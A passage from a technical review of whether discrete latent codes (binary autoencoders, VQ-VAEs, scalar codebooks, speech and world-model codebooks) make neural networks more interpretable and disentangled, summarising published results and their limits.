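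Training can keep binary features from firing constantly. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) discouraged frequent firing in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* by adding a penalty on the features' entropy across each batch of training examples. Their autoencoder had more active features than any alternative in four of the five layers tested, but not the best interpretability scores. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, it had 5,464 active features with an average score of 0.360, compared with 3,417 and 0.440 for a TopK autoencoder. Cho and colleagues attribute the low average to complex features that are hard to put into words.

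Cho and colleagues also combined several bits into one feature with more levels, while keeping the number of available features the same. Going from one bit to four lowered the reconstruction error from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. The average score rose slightly, to 0.376. If information hidden in strengths were the main obstacle to interpretation, features with 16 levels should have scored worse than features with two. They suggest that one-bit features split continuous attributes, such as colours, into several pieces.

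### How much a discrete latent can carry

A code from a list of 512 carries at most $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. This limit holds however the network was trained, and a person can look at examples of all 512 codes. For a continuous vector, the only guaranteed limit on information comes from its numerical precision.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a latent has several variables. Some world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change, use 32 variables with 32 values each. The variables together carry up to

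$$32 \times \log_2 32 = 160 \text{ bits}, \qquad 32^{32} = 2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48} \text{ states}$$

Listing the values of each variable separately takes only 1,024 entries, but listing the joint states at a billion per second would take about $5 \times 10^{31}$ years. The 160 bits have the same capacity as five 32-bit numbers, and few people would call a network transparent because its latent was only five numbers long. Even with the 9-bit code, a network that emits one code per step can carry 9,000 bits over 1,000 steps.

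The large number of states matters because the meaning may be in the combination of variables rather than in each one separately. This can happen even when each variable has only two possible values. Suppose a network has to pass on one bit $y$. It generates a random bit $a$ and stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ equals $a$ if $y = 0$ and the opposite of $a$ if $y = 1$. Each stored bit is on half the time whatever $y$ is, so examples of either one alone reveal nothing about $y$, but comparing the two gives $y$ exactly.

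Mahinpei and colleagues showed something similar with real data. They took images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random dividing planes through the space of pixel values. Each plane gave a meaningless yes-or-no concept, namely which side of it an image fell on. A network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these concepts:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
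|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Hard concepts leaked less at every size, so limiting the values helped. But 100 bits with no meaning a person could name still carried a lot of information about the digits.

The limit also applies only to information that passes through the discrete latent. Espinosa Zarlenga counts bypasses, which carry other information around the labelled concepts, as a route for leakage. The transcoders that Quirke and colleagues emphasise have one, a linear connection from input to output that improves reconstruction. The transcoders' features are binary, but this connection contributes a continuous part of the output that the features don't describe.

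### Short descriptions as a measure of interpretability

Counting bits can also serve to compare explanations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to say which features are active and how strong each one is. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length is at most about

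$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits per strength, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. A one-hot code, at the other extreme, has a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for it, but their formula yields about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied its two terms instead of adding them. With either figure, the sparse autoencoder has the shortest description of the three, but it loses 7% of the variance.

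If features are only on or off, $B$ is zero in the same formula and the description shrinks to about 950 bits. Binarising removes only the third of the original length that encoded feature strengths. The other two thirds specify which features are active, and a binary autoencoder still has to transmit that. It may also need more features to reach the same accuracy.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the measure on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. They rounded each strength to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error. This made the features discrete, but 32 levels can still carry hidden information. The autoencoder with the shortest description had learned pen strokes that several digits share. Denser autoencoders learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned something close to whole training images. Large codebooks may have the same problem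 as the sparser autoencoders, because a code that stands for only one memorised example has a clear meaning but explains very little.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require both a short description and "independent additivity", which means that a person can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. The pair of bits that hides $y$ fails the second requirement even though its description is only two bits long. A linear decoder satisfies it for the reconstructed activations, but later layers can combine the features in other ways.

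Brevity may even conflict with clear meanings. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring one meaning per feature can't improve the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and often worsens it. If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of photographs, always together, one "dog and leash" feature describes both with a single activation. Separate features need two activations to avoid leaving out the dog or the leash. The dog and leash are each either present or absent, so continuous strengths don't cause the mixing in this example.

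How much a representation loses by having clear meanings depends largely on how often concepts occur together, and for some data it loses nothing. Mixed meanings are therefore not always as unavoidable as Quirke and colleagues suspect. Mencattini and colleagues also checked common measures of polysemanticity on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly behaved as a valid measure should, and scores based on a language model's explanations did worse than much simpler ones. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the scores that Quirke and Cho report.

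Description length also does not favour discrete features as such. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to choose how many continuous dimensions each feature in a vision model should have. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the further problem of what the description should cover. Its method looks for the fewest parts of a network's weights that matter for a given input, but the paper calls this a proxy because a few parts can still perform a complicated computation.

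## Whether discrete codes line up with separate factors of the data

Premise 2 requires a latent to have one axis for colour and another for shape. Limiting the values the latent can take does not by itself produce these separate axes. Researchers usually test for them on artificial image datasets, where they know the colour, size and position of every object. They train a network without these labels and then compare its latent with the true factors.

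### Why a continuous latent space can rotate

Most of these networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each latent entry, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution they define. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for straying from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

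$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

Suppose an image has means (3, 4) and both variances are 0.1. Rotating the latent space so that this point moves to (5, 0) leaves the penalty unchanged, because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². The cloud of random draws around the point is round, so rotation doesn't change its shape. The decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer, so the reconstruction stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't favor a latent with one factor per axis over one that mixes two factors on both axes.

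The argument depends on the two variances being equal. If they differ, the cloud is an ellipse, and rotation tilts it into a shape the encoder can't produce, because the encoder sets each entry's variance separately. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) point out that equal variances can arise when two factors affect the image about equally, as horizontal and vertical position do. They trained 50 VAEs on images that varied only in these two factors. Even the best, fifth-best and tenth-best latent spaces were rotated, and the disentanglement score depended strongly on the angle of rotation.

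The problem can also be reduced while keeping the latent continuous. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had already shown that it comes from the rotational symmetry of the standard Gaussian prior. Simple changes to the prior improved disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction.

### How a grid of categories resists rotation

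Friede and colleagues replaced each Gaussian entry with a categorical variable, trained with the Gumbel-softmax approximation. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so the researchers gave the categories an order by mapping category $j$ of $m$ to the number $(j-1)/(m-1)$. With five categories, the values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and two such variables form a 5 × 5 grid.

Rotating this grid by 45 degrees moves the point (0.25, 0) to about (0.18, 0.18), which isn't a grid point. The only rotations that map the grid onto itself are quarter turns about its centre, and these just swap or reverse the axes. Nearest neighbours on the grid differ in one variable, while diagonal neighbours are √2 times farther apart. During training, the random draw sometimes picks a category next to the intended one, which does less harm if the neighbouring category stands for a similar image. Training therefore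 tends to place similar images next to each other, so a small change in one factor moves the latent along one axis.

The second half of this argument depends on the order that Friede and colleagues added to the categories. In a plain one-hot variable, all categories are equally far apart, so nothing pushes similar images into adjacent categories.

They compared the categorical and Gaussian models on six datasets with six disentanglement scores, training each model 300 times per dataset. The categorical model had the better median in 31 of the 36 combinations of dataset and score. They relied mainly on the mutual information gap. For each factor, this score is the difference between the information that the most informative and second most informative latent entries carry about the factor, divided by the factor's entropy. The categorical model scored higher on this measure for every dataset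 except SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, with median gains from 50% to 336%.

These percentages are large partly because the Gaussian scores were so low. The table gives the median gap, out of a possible 100, for models with and without an extra penalty on statistical dependence between latent entries:

| Dataset | Gaussian, with penalty | Categorical, no penalty | Categorical, with penalty |
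|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 17.4 | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| C-dSprites | 14.3 | 9.4 | 15.5 |
| SmallNORB | 25.3 | 19.0 | 23.2 |
| Cars3D | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| Shapes3D | 34.7 | 28.8 | 42.4 |
| MPI3D | 11.1 | 12.8 | 30.5 |

On MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding objects, the penalised categorical model scored almost three times as high as the Gaussian one, but its score of 30.5 is still far from what a separate variable for each factor would give. Without the penalty, the categorical model beat the penalised Gaussian model only on MPI3D. Making the latent discrete helped, but it didn't replace the methods researchers had developed for continuous latents.

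Friede and colleagues also trained categorical models with a small number of labelled images, but this didn't fully separate the factors either. In the model they illustrate, object colour, object size, camera angle and background colour were visibly separate, while object shape and the arm's two joint movements stayed partly mixed.

Their most useful practical finding may be a way to choose between trained models without labels. Some of their categorical models still had variables that blended several categories after training. The researchers rounded these variables to a single category and measured how much the loss changed. Models with a small change tended to be better disentangled, and picking them gave gaps 22% above the median on average. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation isn't strong, but it is notable because Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging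 Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, had found no way to identify well-disentangled continuous models without supervision.

### A small codebook for each dimension

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, took a more direct route to a grid. Their autoencoder gives each latent dimension $j$ its own codebook $V_j$ of ten learned numbers and rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one:

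$$z_j = \arg\min_{v \in V_j} \left|\text{enc}(x)_j - v\right|$$

Two dimensions with ten possible values each can produce 100 combinations from only 20 numbers, so each number appears in ten combinations. If training changes one number, all ten change. Hsu and colleagues expected this sharing to encourage the decoder to treat each number consistently. With 100 separate code vectors, training could change any one of them without affecting the rest.

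They combined the codebooks with unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training and so favours simpler functions. They conjecture that the simplest way to turn a grid of codes into images is close to the way the images were made.

To score the result, they measured the share of each factor's entropy that each latent entry accounts for, $N_{ij} = I(s_i; z_j)/H(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is a factor, $z_j$ is a latent entry, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. They computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Modularity measures how far each entry concerns a single factor, and explicitness measures how well a linear readout recovers each factor. Compactness is high if only one latent entry carries information about each factor.

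With $n_s$ factors and $n_z$ latent entries, modularity is

$$\text{modularity} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n_z}\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}} - \dfrac{1}{n_s}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{n_s}}$$

Consider an example with two factors, colour and shape, and two entries. The first entry accounts for 90% of the colour entropy and 10% of the shape entropy, so its largest share is 0.9 of the total. The second carries information only about shape, so its largest share is 1. The average is 0.95, and rescaling gives (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9.

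Modularity is closest to what premise 2 needs, because a person who reads or changes one entry wants it to concern one factor. Ridgeway and Mozer argued that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement, but compactness should not. The mutual information gap, the main score in Friede and colleagues' study, measures compactness. On MPI3D, their unpenalised categorical model improved the median gap by 104% but a modularity score by only 2%. Their main results are therefore better evidence of whether one entry holds most of a factor than of whether that entry is free of other factors.

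Hsu and colleagues' results bear on modularity directly. These are averages over four image datasets from the published version of their paper:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Best earlier method, the continuous β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| VQ-VAE with strong weight decay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
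| Scalar codebooks, no weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| One shared scalar codebook, strong weight decay | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Scalar codebooks, strong weight decay | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A modularity of 0.76 means the leading factor accounts for roughly 79% of the information in a typical latent entry, compared with about half in the plain autoencoder. But the ordinary VQ-VAE, which is just as discrete, did no better than the continuous β-VAE (a VAE with a heavier penalty term). Weight decay added 0.11 to the VQ-VAE's modularity and 0.13 to the scalar codebooks'. Hsu and colleagues also tuned weight decay for the plain autoencoder, which still scored lower, so weight decay isn't enough without quantisation.

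In an earlier version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues reported a modularity of 0.66 and an explicitness of only 0.22 for the VQ-VAE with weight decay, and attributed the low explicitness to scoring its codes as categories. The published explicitness is 0.87, slightly above that of the scalar codebooks, so the experiment no longer suggests that vector quantisation makes factors hard to recover with a simple readout. Hsu and colleagues say the VQ-VAE does this well only because they score which code is selected, rather than the 64-number vector that the decoder receives.

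Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, retested several of these methods on the same four datasets, with 1.5 latent entries per factor instead of two. Scalar codebooks reached a modularity of 0.65, the VQ-VAE 0.57 and the best continuous method 0.56. Scalar codebooks' lead over continuous methods was about half as large as in the original study. The VQ-VAE outperformed scalar codebooks on one dataset, and the β-VAE did so on another.

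The two studies disagree more clearly about which kind of quantisation is better. On an older disentanglement score, scalar codebooks got 0.59 and the VQ-VAE with weight decay got 0.43 in Hsu and colleagues' study, but they got 0.59 and 0.62 in Velasquez Olivera and colleagues' retest. Both discrete methods scored far above the best continuous method in the retest, which got 0.31. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) supports scalar codes, reporting a notable drop in disentanglement with vector quantisation on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes. However, it favours a single codebook shared by all dimensions, which lowered modularity from 0.76 to 0.68 in Hsu and colleagues' test.

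The highest modularity in the retest, 0.68, came from Velasquez Olivera and colleagues' own method. It also quantises, but it gives each slot a fixed random vector as a label. The model uses this label to extract the slot's value from the encoder's output, quantises the value, and then uses the label again to combine it with the others into the decoder's input vector. In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) combined quantisation with pressure for statistically independent latents and a decoder in which each latent has little influence on the effects of the others. Adding existing versions of the three together brought no significant benefit. After they adapted each one, the combination did better than earlier methods, and removing any of the three made it worse.

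### Independent codes that mix colour and shape

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that no method can reliably disentangle factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data and a model that favours some solutions over others. For any set of independent continuous factors, there is another set with the same distribution in which each factor depends on all the original ones. Both sets can generate the same images, so no one can tell from the images which set is real. With Gaussian factors, a rotation produces the second set. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result also holds for distributions that rotation would change, such as uniform ones. In that case, one can convert each uniform factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert the results back.

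As stated in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the theorem assumes that the factors have a probability density, which discrete factors don't. That might suggest that discrete codes escape the problem, but the scrambled pair of codes from earlier is enough to rule this out. Suppose colour $c$ and shape $s$ are independent and all their values are equally common, and the network again stores

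$$z_1 = c, \qquad z_2 = (c + s) \bmod 4$$

The second code equals the shape for red objects ($c = 0$) and the shape plus one for green objects ($c = 1$), with 3 wrapping round to 0. For every colour, the four shapes give four different second codes, so all 16 pairs of codes are equally common. The two codes are therefore independent and uniform, like the true factors, but changing only an object's colour means changing both codes.

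Any one-to-one assignment of the 16 objects to the 16 code pairs makes the codes independent and uniform, and there are 16!, or about 21 trillion, such assignments. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of them, about one in 18 billion, keep colour in one code and shape in the other. A discrete latent with perfectly independent codes could use any of the 21 trillion assignments.

The modularity score doesn't reliably detect the mixing. The second code on its own carries no information about colour or shape, so its term in the formula is zero divided by zero. In a finite sample, the estimates would be small random numbers and the term would be noise. The explicitness score does detect the mixing. A linear readout recovers the colour perfectly but predicts the shape no better than chance, so the score is 0.5.

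Uneven frequencies can help separate the factors. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (2010) studies mixing by this kind of wrap-around addition when the number of values is prime. If one factor is uniform, its sum with another factor is independent of that other factor, and nobody can tell the mixed codes from unmixed ones. If no factor is uniform, mixing makes the codes dependent. Suppose 10% of objects are red and, independently, 20% are stars. A code that is on for objects that are red or a star, but not both, is on for 20% of the objects that aren't red and 80% of those that are. The code depends on colour, so a penalty on dependence between codes would count against pairing it with a code for colour.

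The standard benchmarks rule out this kind of help. Shapes3D has 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 15 camera angles, 8 sizes and 4 shapes, and its 480,000 images cover each combination once. Its factors are therefore exactly uniform and independent, so independence alone can't explain why quantised models separated them.

Other preferences in the training set-up probably led the codes to line up with separate factors. On an ordered grid, the mixed code moves a red circle from (0, 0) to (1, 1) when it turns green, which is √2 steps instead of one. The pressure that Friede and colleagues describe would discourage this longer move if red and green images look similar. Strong weight decay may also discourage the mixed code, because the decoder has to subtract one code from the other and wrap round to find the shape. The pressure that Friede and colleagues describe depends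 on factors having a natural order, as size and angle do but circle, square, triangle and star do not. Object shape was one of the factors that stayed partly mixed in their model, though the model also blurred the shapes in its images. Hsu and colleagues write that they don't understand why their method works as well as it does.

They also worry that they fitted their method to the benchmarks, whose factors are discrete like their codes. Some factors have more values than a codebook does. The robot arm in MPI3D takes 40 positions in each of two directions, and their model handled these by using several ten-value entries for one factor. Its modularity was lowest on MPI3D, at 0.61. Real images vary continuously in lighting and position, and their factors are rarely independent, so the benchmark scores may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

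### What the theorems guarantee

A set of factors is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the factors. Several theorems since 2022 guarantee identifiability, and they show what conditions a discrete representation needs to meet besides being discrete.

*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) proves that the bins of continuous factors can be recovered when the factors' density jumps at the bin edges. For example, suppose the lamp in a set of room photographs is almost always dim or bright, and very rarely set between 40% and 60%. The density of lamp settings then drops sharply at 40% and rises sharply at 60%, whatever the camera angle. The theorem requires at least one such jump for every factor, and together the jumps must form a grid lined up with the factors. The process that turns factors into images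 can bend this grid, but it preserves the jumps if it is smooth and reversible. Any smooth, reversible map that straightens the jumps back into a grid recovers each factor's bin, though the factors may come out in a different order or reversed.

The factors don't have to be independent, which makes this assumption more realistic than a uniform benchmark. But the theorem identifies only the bin, so a person could learn that the lamp is dim without learning whether it is at 10% or 30%. The theorem also places the bin edges where the data have jumps. A quantiser with fixed bins, such as finite scalar quantisation, doesn't set its edges this way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its codes match the factors.

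Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned the theorem into a training penalty. The penalty estimates the density of the latent values, rewards steep changes in that density and encourages them to occur at the same place whatever the other latents are. On images of two balls whose continuous coordinates had suitable jumps, the correlation with the true coordinates was 71.1%, against 60.5% for the next-best method. On Shapes3D, adding the penalty to a β-VAE raised a disentanglement score from 69.7 to 80.3. For each setting, they used that same score to pick the best of ten runs. Computing it requires the true factors, so a user without labels might do worse.

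The latent in these experiments was continuous. Hsu and colleagues had reported 81 for scalar codebooks, using the same kind of score on the same images. The two studies used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a continuous latent trained to line up with the factors of the data can apparently score about as high as a quantised one.

Other recent theorems do not use bins. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, identify groups of latent factors from how the factors act on the data, for example by affecting separate parts of it, without assumptions about the factors' distribution. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that independent continuous factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian and the process that generates the data meets an orthogonality condition, which is a strong assumption. This result is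 compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns methods without such assumptions, although the paper presents it as a challenge to that result.

For factors that are actually discrete, Barin Pacela and colleagues cite theorems by Kivva and colleagues (2022) and Kong and colleagues (2024), the latter covering discrete concepts arranged in a hierarchy of causes. They think nobody has yet turned these results into a method that works on realistic data.

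## Whether each learned code keeps one meaning

Premise 3 requires each code to keep one meaning across inputs. Speech is convenient for testing this because linguists already have a list of its discrete units, called phonemes. These are the sounds that distinguish words, such as the "b" in "bat" and the "p" in "pat". Software can mark where each phoneme occurs in a recording, and researchers can then count how often each code coincides with each phoneme.

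### Speech codes and phonemes

In 2017, van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on speech without transcripts. It produced 25 codes per second from a codebook of 128. They labelled each code with the phoneme it most often coincided with, and the labels were right 49.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common of the 41 phonemes would have been right 7.2% of the time. In a related experiment, they gave the decoder the speaker's identity as a separate input, so the codes had little reason to describe the voice. Changing that input produced the same words in another voice. They note in a footnote that training could make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it, so a table with one phoneme per code might miss part of what the codes represent.

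Larger codebooks match phonemes more accurately, but they are harder to interpret. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) reports 64.5% phoneme accuracy with 32,768 codes, about 800 per phoneme.

Later studies often use PNMI, a score from *HuBERT* (2021), a paper on learning speech representations without transcripts. PNMI is the share of the phonemes' entropy that the codes account for. Hsu and colleagues measured the same quantity for each factor and latent entry. If the uncertainty about the phoneme is 4 bits before seeing the code and 1 bit afterwards, the score is 0.75. The score doesn't fall if several codes stand for the same phoneme.

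Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, found many such synonyms. Mimi compresses speech into eight streams of codes, and they studied the first, whose codebook has 2,048 codes. They used recordings of 58 people reading one sentence and 55 reading another. On average, a code's most common phoneme accounted for about 89% of its uses, but a phoneme's most common code accounted for only 39%. Each phoneme was effectively spread over six codes. The PNMI was 0.84, which is 3.8 times the score of randomly assigned codes.

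Synonyms don't violate premise 3, because six codes can all mean "s" and nothing else. The different codes may reflect real differences in sound. A phoneme has variants, called allophones, that depend on the sounds around it. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) found that these variants form separate subclusters in the features of speech models. But someone searching for every "s" would need to know all of its codes.

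A bigger concern is that each phoneme's codes differed between the two sentences. Saloev and colleagues measured this difference on a scale from 0 (no change) to 0.693 (no codes in common). The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled the data between sentences, and "s" and three other phonemes reached the maximum. The 89% figure was calculated within each sentence, where a phoneme occurs in only a few places, so a code that marked one place in the sentence would look just as pure as a code for a phoneme. Showing that a code represents the same phoneme in new contexts would take many more sentences.

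Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) used more varied speech, from audiobooks, in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*. They grouped the continuous features of WavLM, a speech model trained without transcripts, into 125 or 250 clusters and used each cluster as a code. Many codes specialised in particular phonemes, especially vowels, "s", "f", "m" and silence, but similar vowels tended to share codes. The pattern held for all four speech collections they used to form the clusters.

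The training goal seems to explain much of why some speech codes match linguistic units better than others. Zhou and Baevski (2020), in *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning*, found that codes learned by predicting surrounding speech matched phonemes better than codes learned by reconstructing the recording. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) describes a similar divide, in which codes from self-supervised speech models align closely with language and codes from compression systems align weakly. Mimi is a compression system, but its developers also trained its first stream to match the outputs of WavLM, a self-supervised speech model.

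Training without reconstruction isn't enough to give each code one meaning. *PairAlign* (2026) learned its first set of codes by contrasting recordings with each other, and their PNMI was only 0.147. Further training towards shorter code sequences lowered it to 0.080, because the new codes often covered several phonemes.

### The 512 codes of a game-playing agent

A game has objects that a person can name, though it has no standard list of units like the phonemes. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) built IRIS, an agent that learns to play inside its own world model. An autoencoder turns each frame of 64 × 64 pixels into 16 codes from a codebook of 512. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts the next frame's codes from earlier codes and actions. The decoder turns the predicted codes into an image, which the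 agent uses to choose its next action.

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole frame, so it uses its 144 bits per frame (16 codes of 9 bits each) for whatever most reduces the reconstruction error, which may not be what matters in the game. In the Atari game *Alien*, it often erased the player, changed colours and put rewards in the wrong place, so a person could understand every code and still not know where the player was. With 64 codes per frame, it drew the player, colours and rewards correctly.

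Eaton and colleagues tested whether IRIS's codes stood for recognisable things in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained the agent until it stopped improving, then recorded 127,434 transitions from 714 episodes. Each transition consists of a frame, an action and the next frame. To find out what a code responded to, they used Grad-CAM, which estimates from a network's activations and gradients which parts of an image mattered most. They produced a separate heatmap for each code in each frame by masking out the other codes.

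About 90% of the heatmaps contained only zeros, and the researchers discarded them. At 16 codes per frame, there would have been about 2.04 million heatmaps, of which 205,231 remained, covering 477 of the 512 codes. The study's conclusions therefore come from about a tenth of the occasions on which the model used a code. A code with an empty heatmap may still have had an effect, because standard Grad-CAM ignores negative influences.

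They then cut out the highlighted regions and passed them through ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, to get a vector $v_i$ for each crop. A code's consistency was the average cosine similarity between its $n$ crops and their mean $\bar v$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_i, \bar v)$$

Crops with identical vectors score 1, but unrelated crops can still score well above 0. If a code has only two crops, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.71. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without a control, so Eaton and colleagues compared them with the scores of randomly chosen crops. Most codes scored barely higher than the random crops.

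A few codes tracked something recognisable. Code 46 consistently picked out the numbers in the player's inventory, and others picked out grass, water or stone, though even these had crops that didn't fit. Eaton and colleagues also plotted the ten most consistent codes that had at least 500 crops each. Only a few formed clear clusters, and some formed several clusters, which suggests those codes had more than one meaning.

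The meaning could have been in combinations of codes, as with the scrambled colour and shape codes earlier. Eaton and colleagues looked at the two pairs of codes that appeared together most often, and the crops for each pair were very consistent. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of frames, and one pair appeared only in a single episode, where neighbouring frames look alike anyway.

### Why the codes had no need to match objects

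Eaton and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Training optimizes all the codes together to reproduce the whole image, so any code can represent the water as long as the decoder can draw it. The encoder also has so many layers that each code can depend on the entire frame. A code in one corner can contain information about an object in another, and the decoder's output for that code can change depending on the other 15 codes.

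The size of the grid probably makes this worse. With 16 codes for 64 × 64 pixels, each code has to account for an average area of 16 × 16 pixels, which can easily contain several of Crafter's small objects. A code for one patch might have to mean "grass with a tree on the left" even if the encoder used only local information.

Some of the inconsistency may come from how Eaton and colleagues measured it. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may have missed similarities between small pieces of game graphics, although it detected some, since a few codes scored clearly better than random crops. A code for something that affects the whole frame, such as nightfall, would also have looked inconsistent because it has no characteristic object to crop.

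The study also covers only one model in one game, and it has no continuous baseline. Eaton and colleagues could have trained a continuous autoencoder on the same frames and tested directions in its latent space the same way. Those directions might have been even less consistent than the codes. The results are good evidence against the claim Eaton and colleagues set out to test, that quantisation is enough to make a world model interpretable, but they don't show whether discrete codes are easier or harder to interpret than continuous latents.

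### Codes for the properties of objects

Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, got much more consistent codes by building objects and their properties into the architecture. Their encoder has several "slots" that compete for parts of an image, so each slot tends to represent one object. Every slot is divided into the same series of blocks, and each block has its own codebook that all the slots share. If block 7 represents colour, a ball and a cylinder both get their colour code from the same codebook.

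Wu and colleagues trained their model on CLEVR-Easy, a set of computer-generated scenes with objects in three shapes and eight colours, without specifying which block should represent colour. They then collected the objects to which the model assigned a particular code. Of the three codes they show from block 7, one matched grey objects, one purple and one teal. Block 3 tracked size, but changing its code also moved the object, perhaps because nearer objects look larger. These examples don't measure consistency across all the codes, so they don't show how many were as consistent as the three for colour.

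On CLEVR-Easy, a version of the model that gave each object a single code couldn't separate the objects or reconstruct the image. On a simpler dataset of flat shapes, Wu and colleagues generated new images and counted how many obeyed the dataset's rules. The share was 0% with one block per object, 2% with two and 76% with four, but fell to 55% with 16.

Like IRIS, this model learns by reconstructing whole images, so Eaton and colleagues' first reason can't be the full explanation. Reconstruction can produce meaningful codes if the architecture limits what each code can represent, even though it doesn't require a code to match an object. In this model, those limits came mostly from the shared codebooks and the competition between slots.

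Wu and colleagues also included a continuous baseline, SysBinder, which has similar slots and blocks but no quantisation. In one test, a second network had to find the odd one out among four objects using only the first model's latents. It was trained on nine shapes and four colours, then tested on three new shapes and three new colours, all of which the first model had already been trained on. In another test, the second network had to look up a number for each object's shape, colour and material, then add the highest ones. This test used new combinations of familiar properties.

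| Latents given to the second network | Odd one out, new shapes and colours | Sum of properties, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, code vectors | 99.1% | 71.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, code numbers | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| VQ-VAE on image patches, code vectors | 55.6% | 18.8% |

The discrete codes had a large advantage in the first test and almost none in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. Finding the odd one out means checking whether two objects have the same property, which is easier if the same colour always gives the same vector. In SysBinder, two blue objects have slightly different vectors, and the second network can learn to rely on these irrelevant differences.

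The score for code numbers shows that these codes have synonyms too. Two codes can both mean blue, but the numbers 12 and 40 alone give a network no sign that they are related. The vectors attached to the codes can provide that information if they are close together. So the best result came from discrete codes whose continuous vectors also carried useful information. Shrinking the codebook to remove synonyms isn't straightforward, since the model failed to train properly on the flat shapes with fewer than 32 codes per block, although there were only seven colours and 12 shapes.

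All the objects in these tests came from simple synthetic scenes. Wu and colleagues also point out that position and pose vary continuously in the real world, while every latent in their model is discrete.

### Adding codes to a finished video model

Liu instead added a codebook to V-JEPA 2 after the model had finished training. V-JEPA 2 had learned by predicting hidden parts of videos in its own latent space, and Liu kept it frozen so that it couldn't adapt to the codes. Any difference in the codes between types of video therefore had to come from what V-JEPA 2 had learned, although the quantiser set the boundaries between codes.

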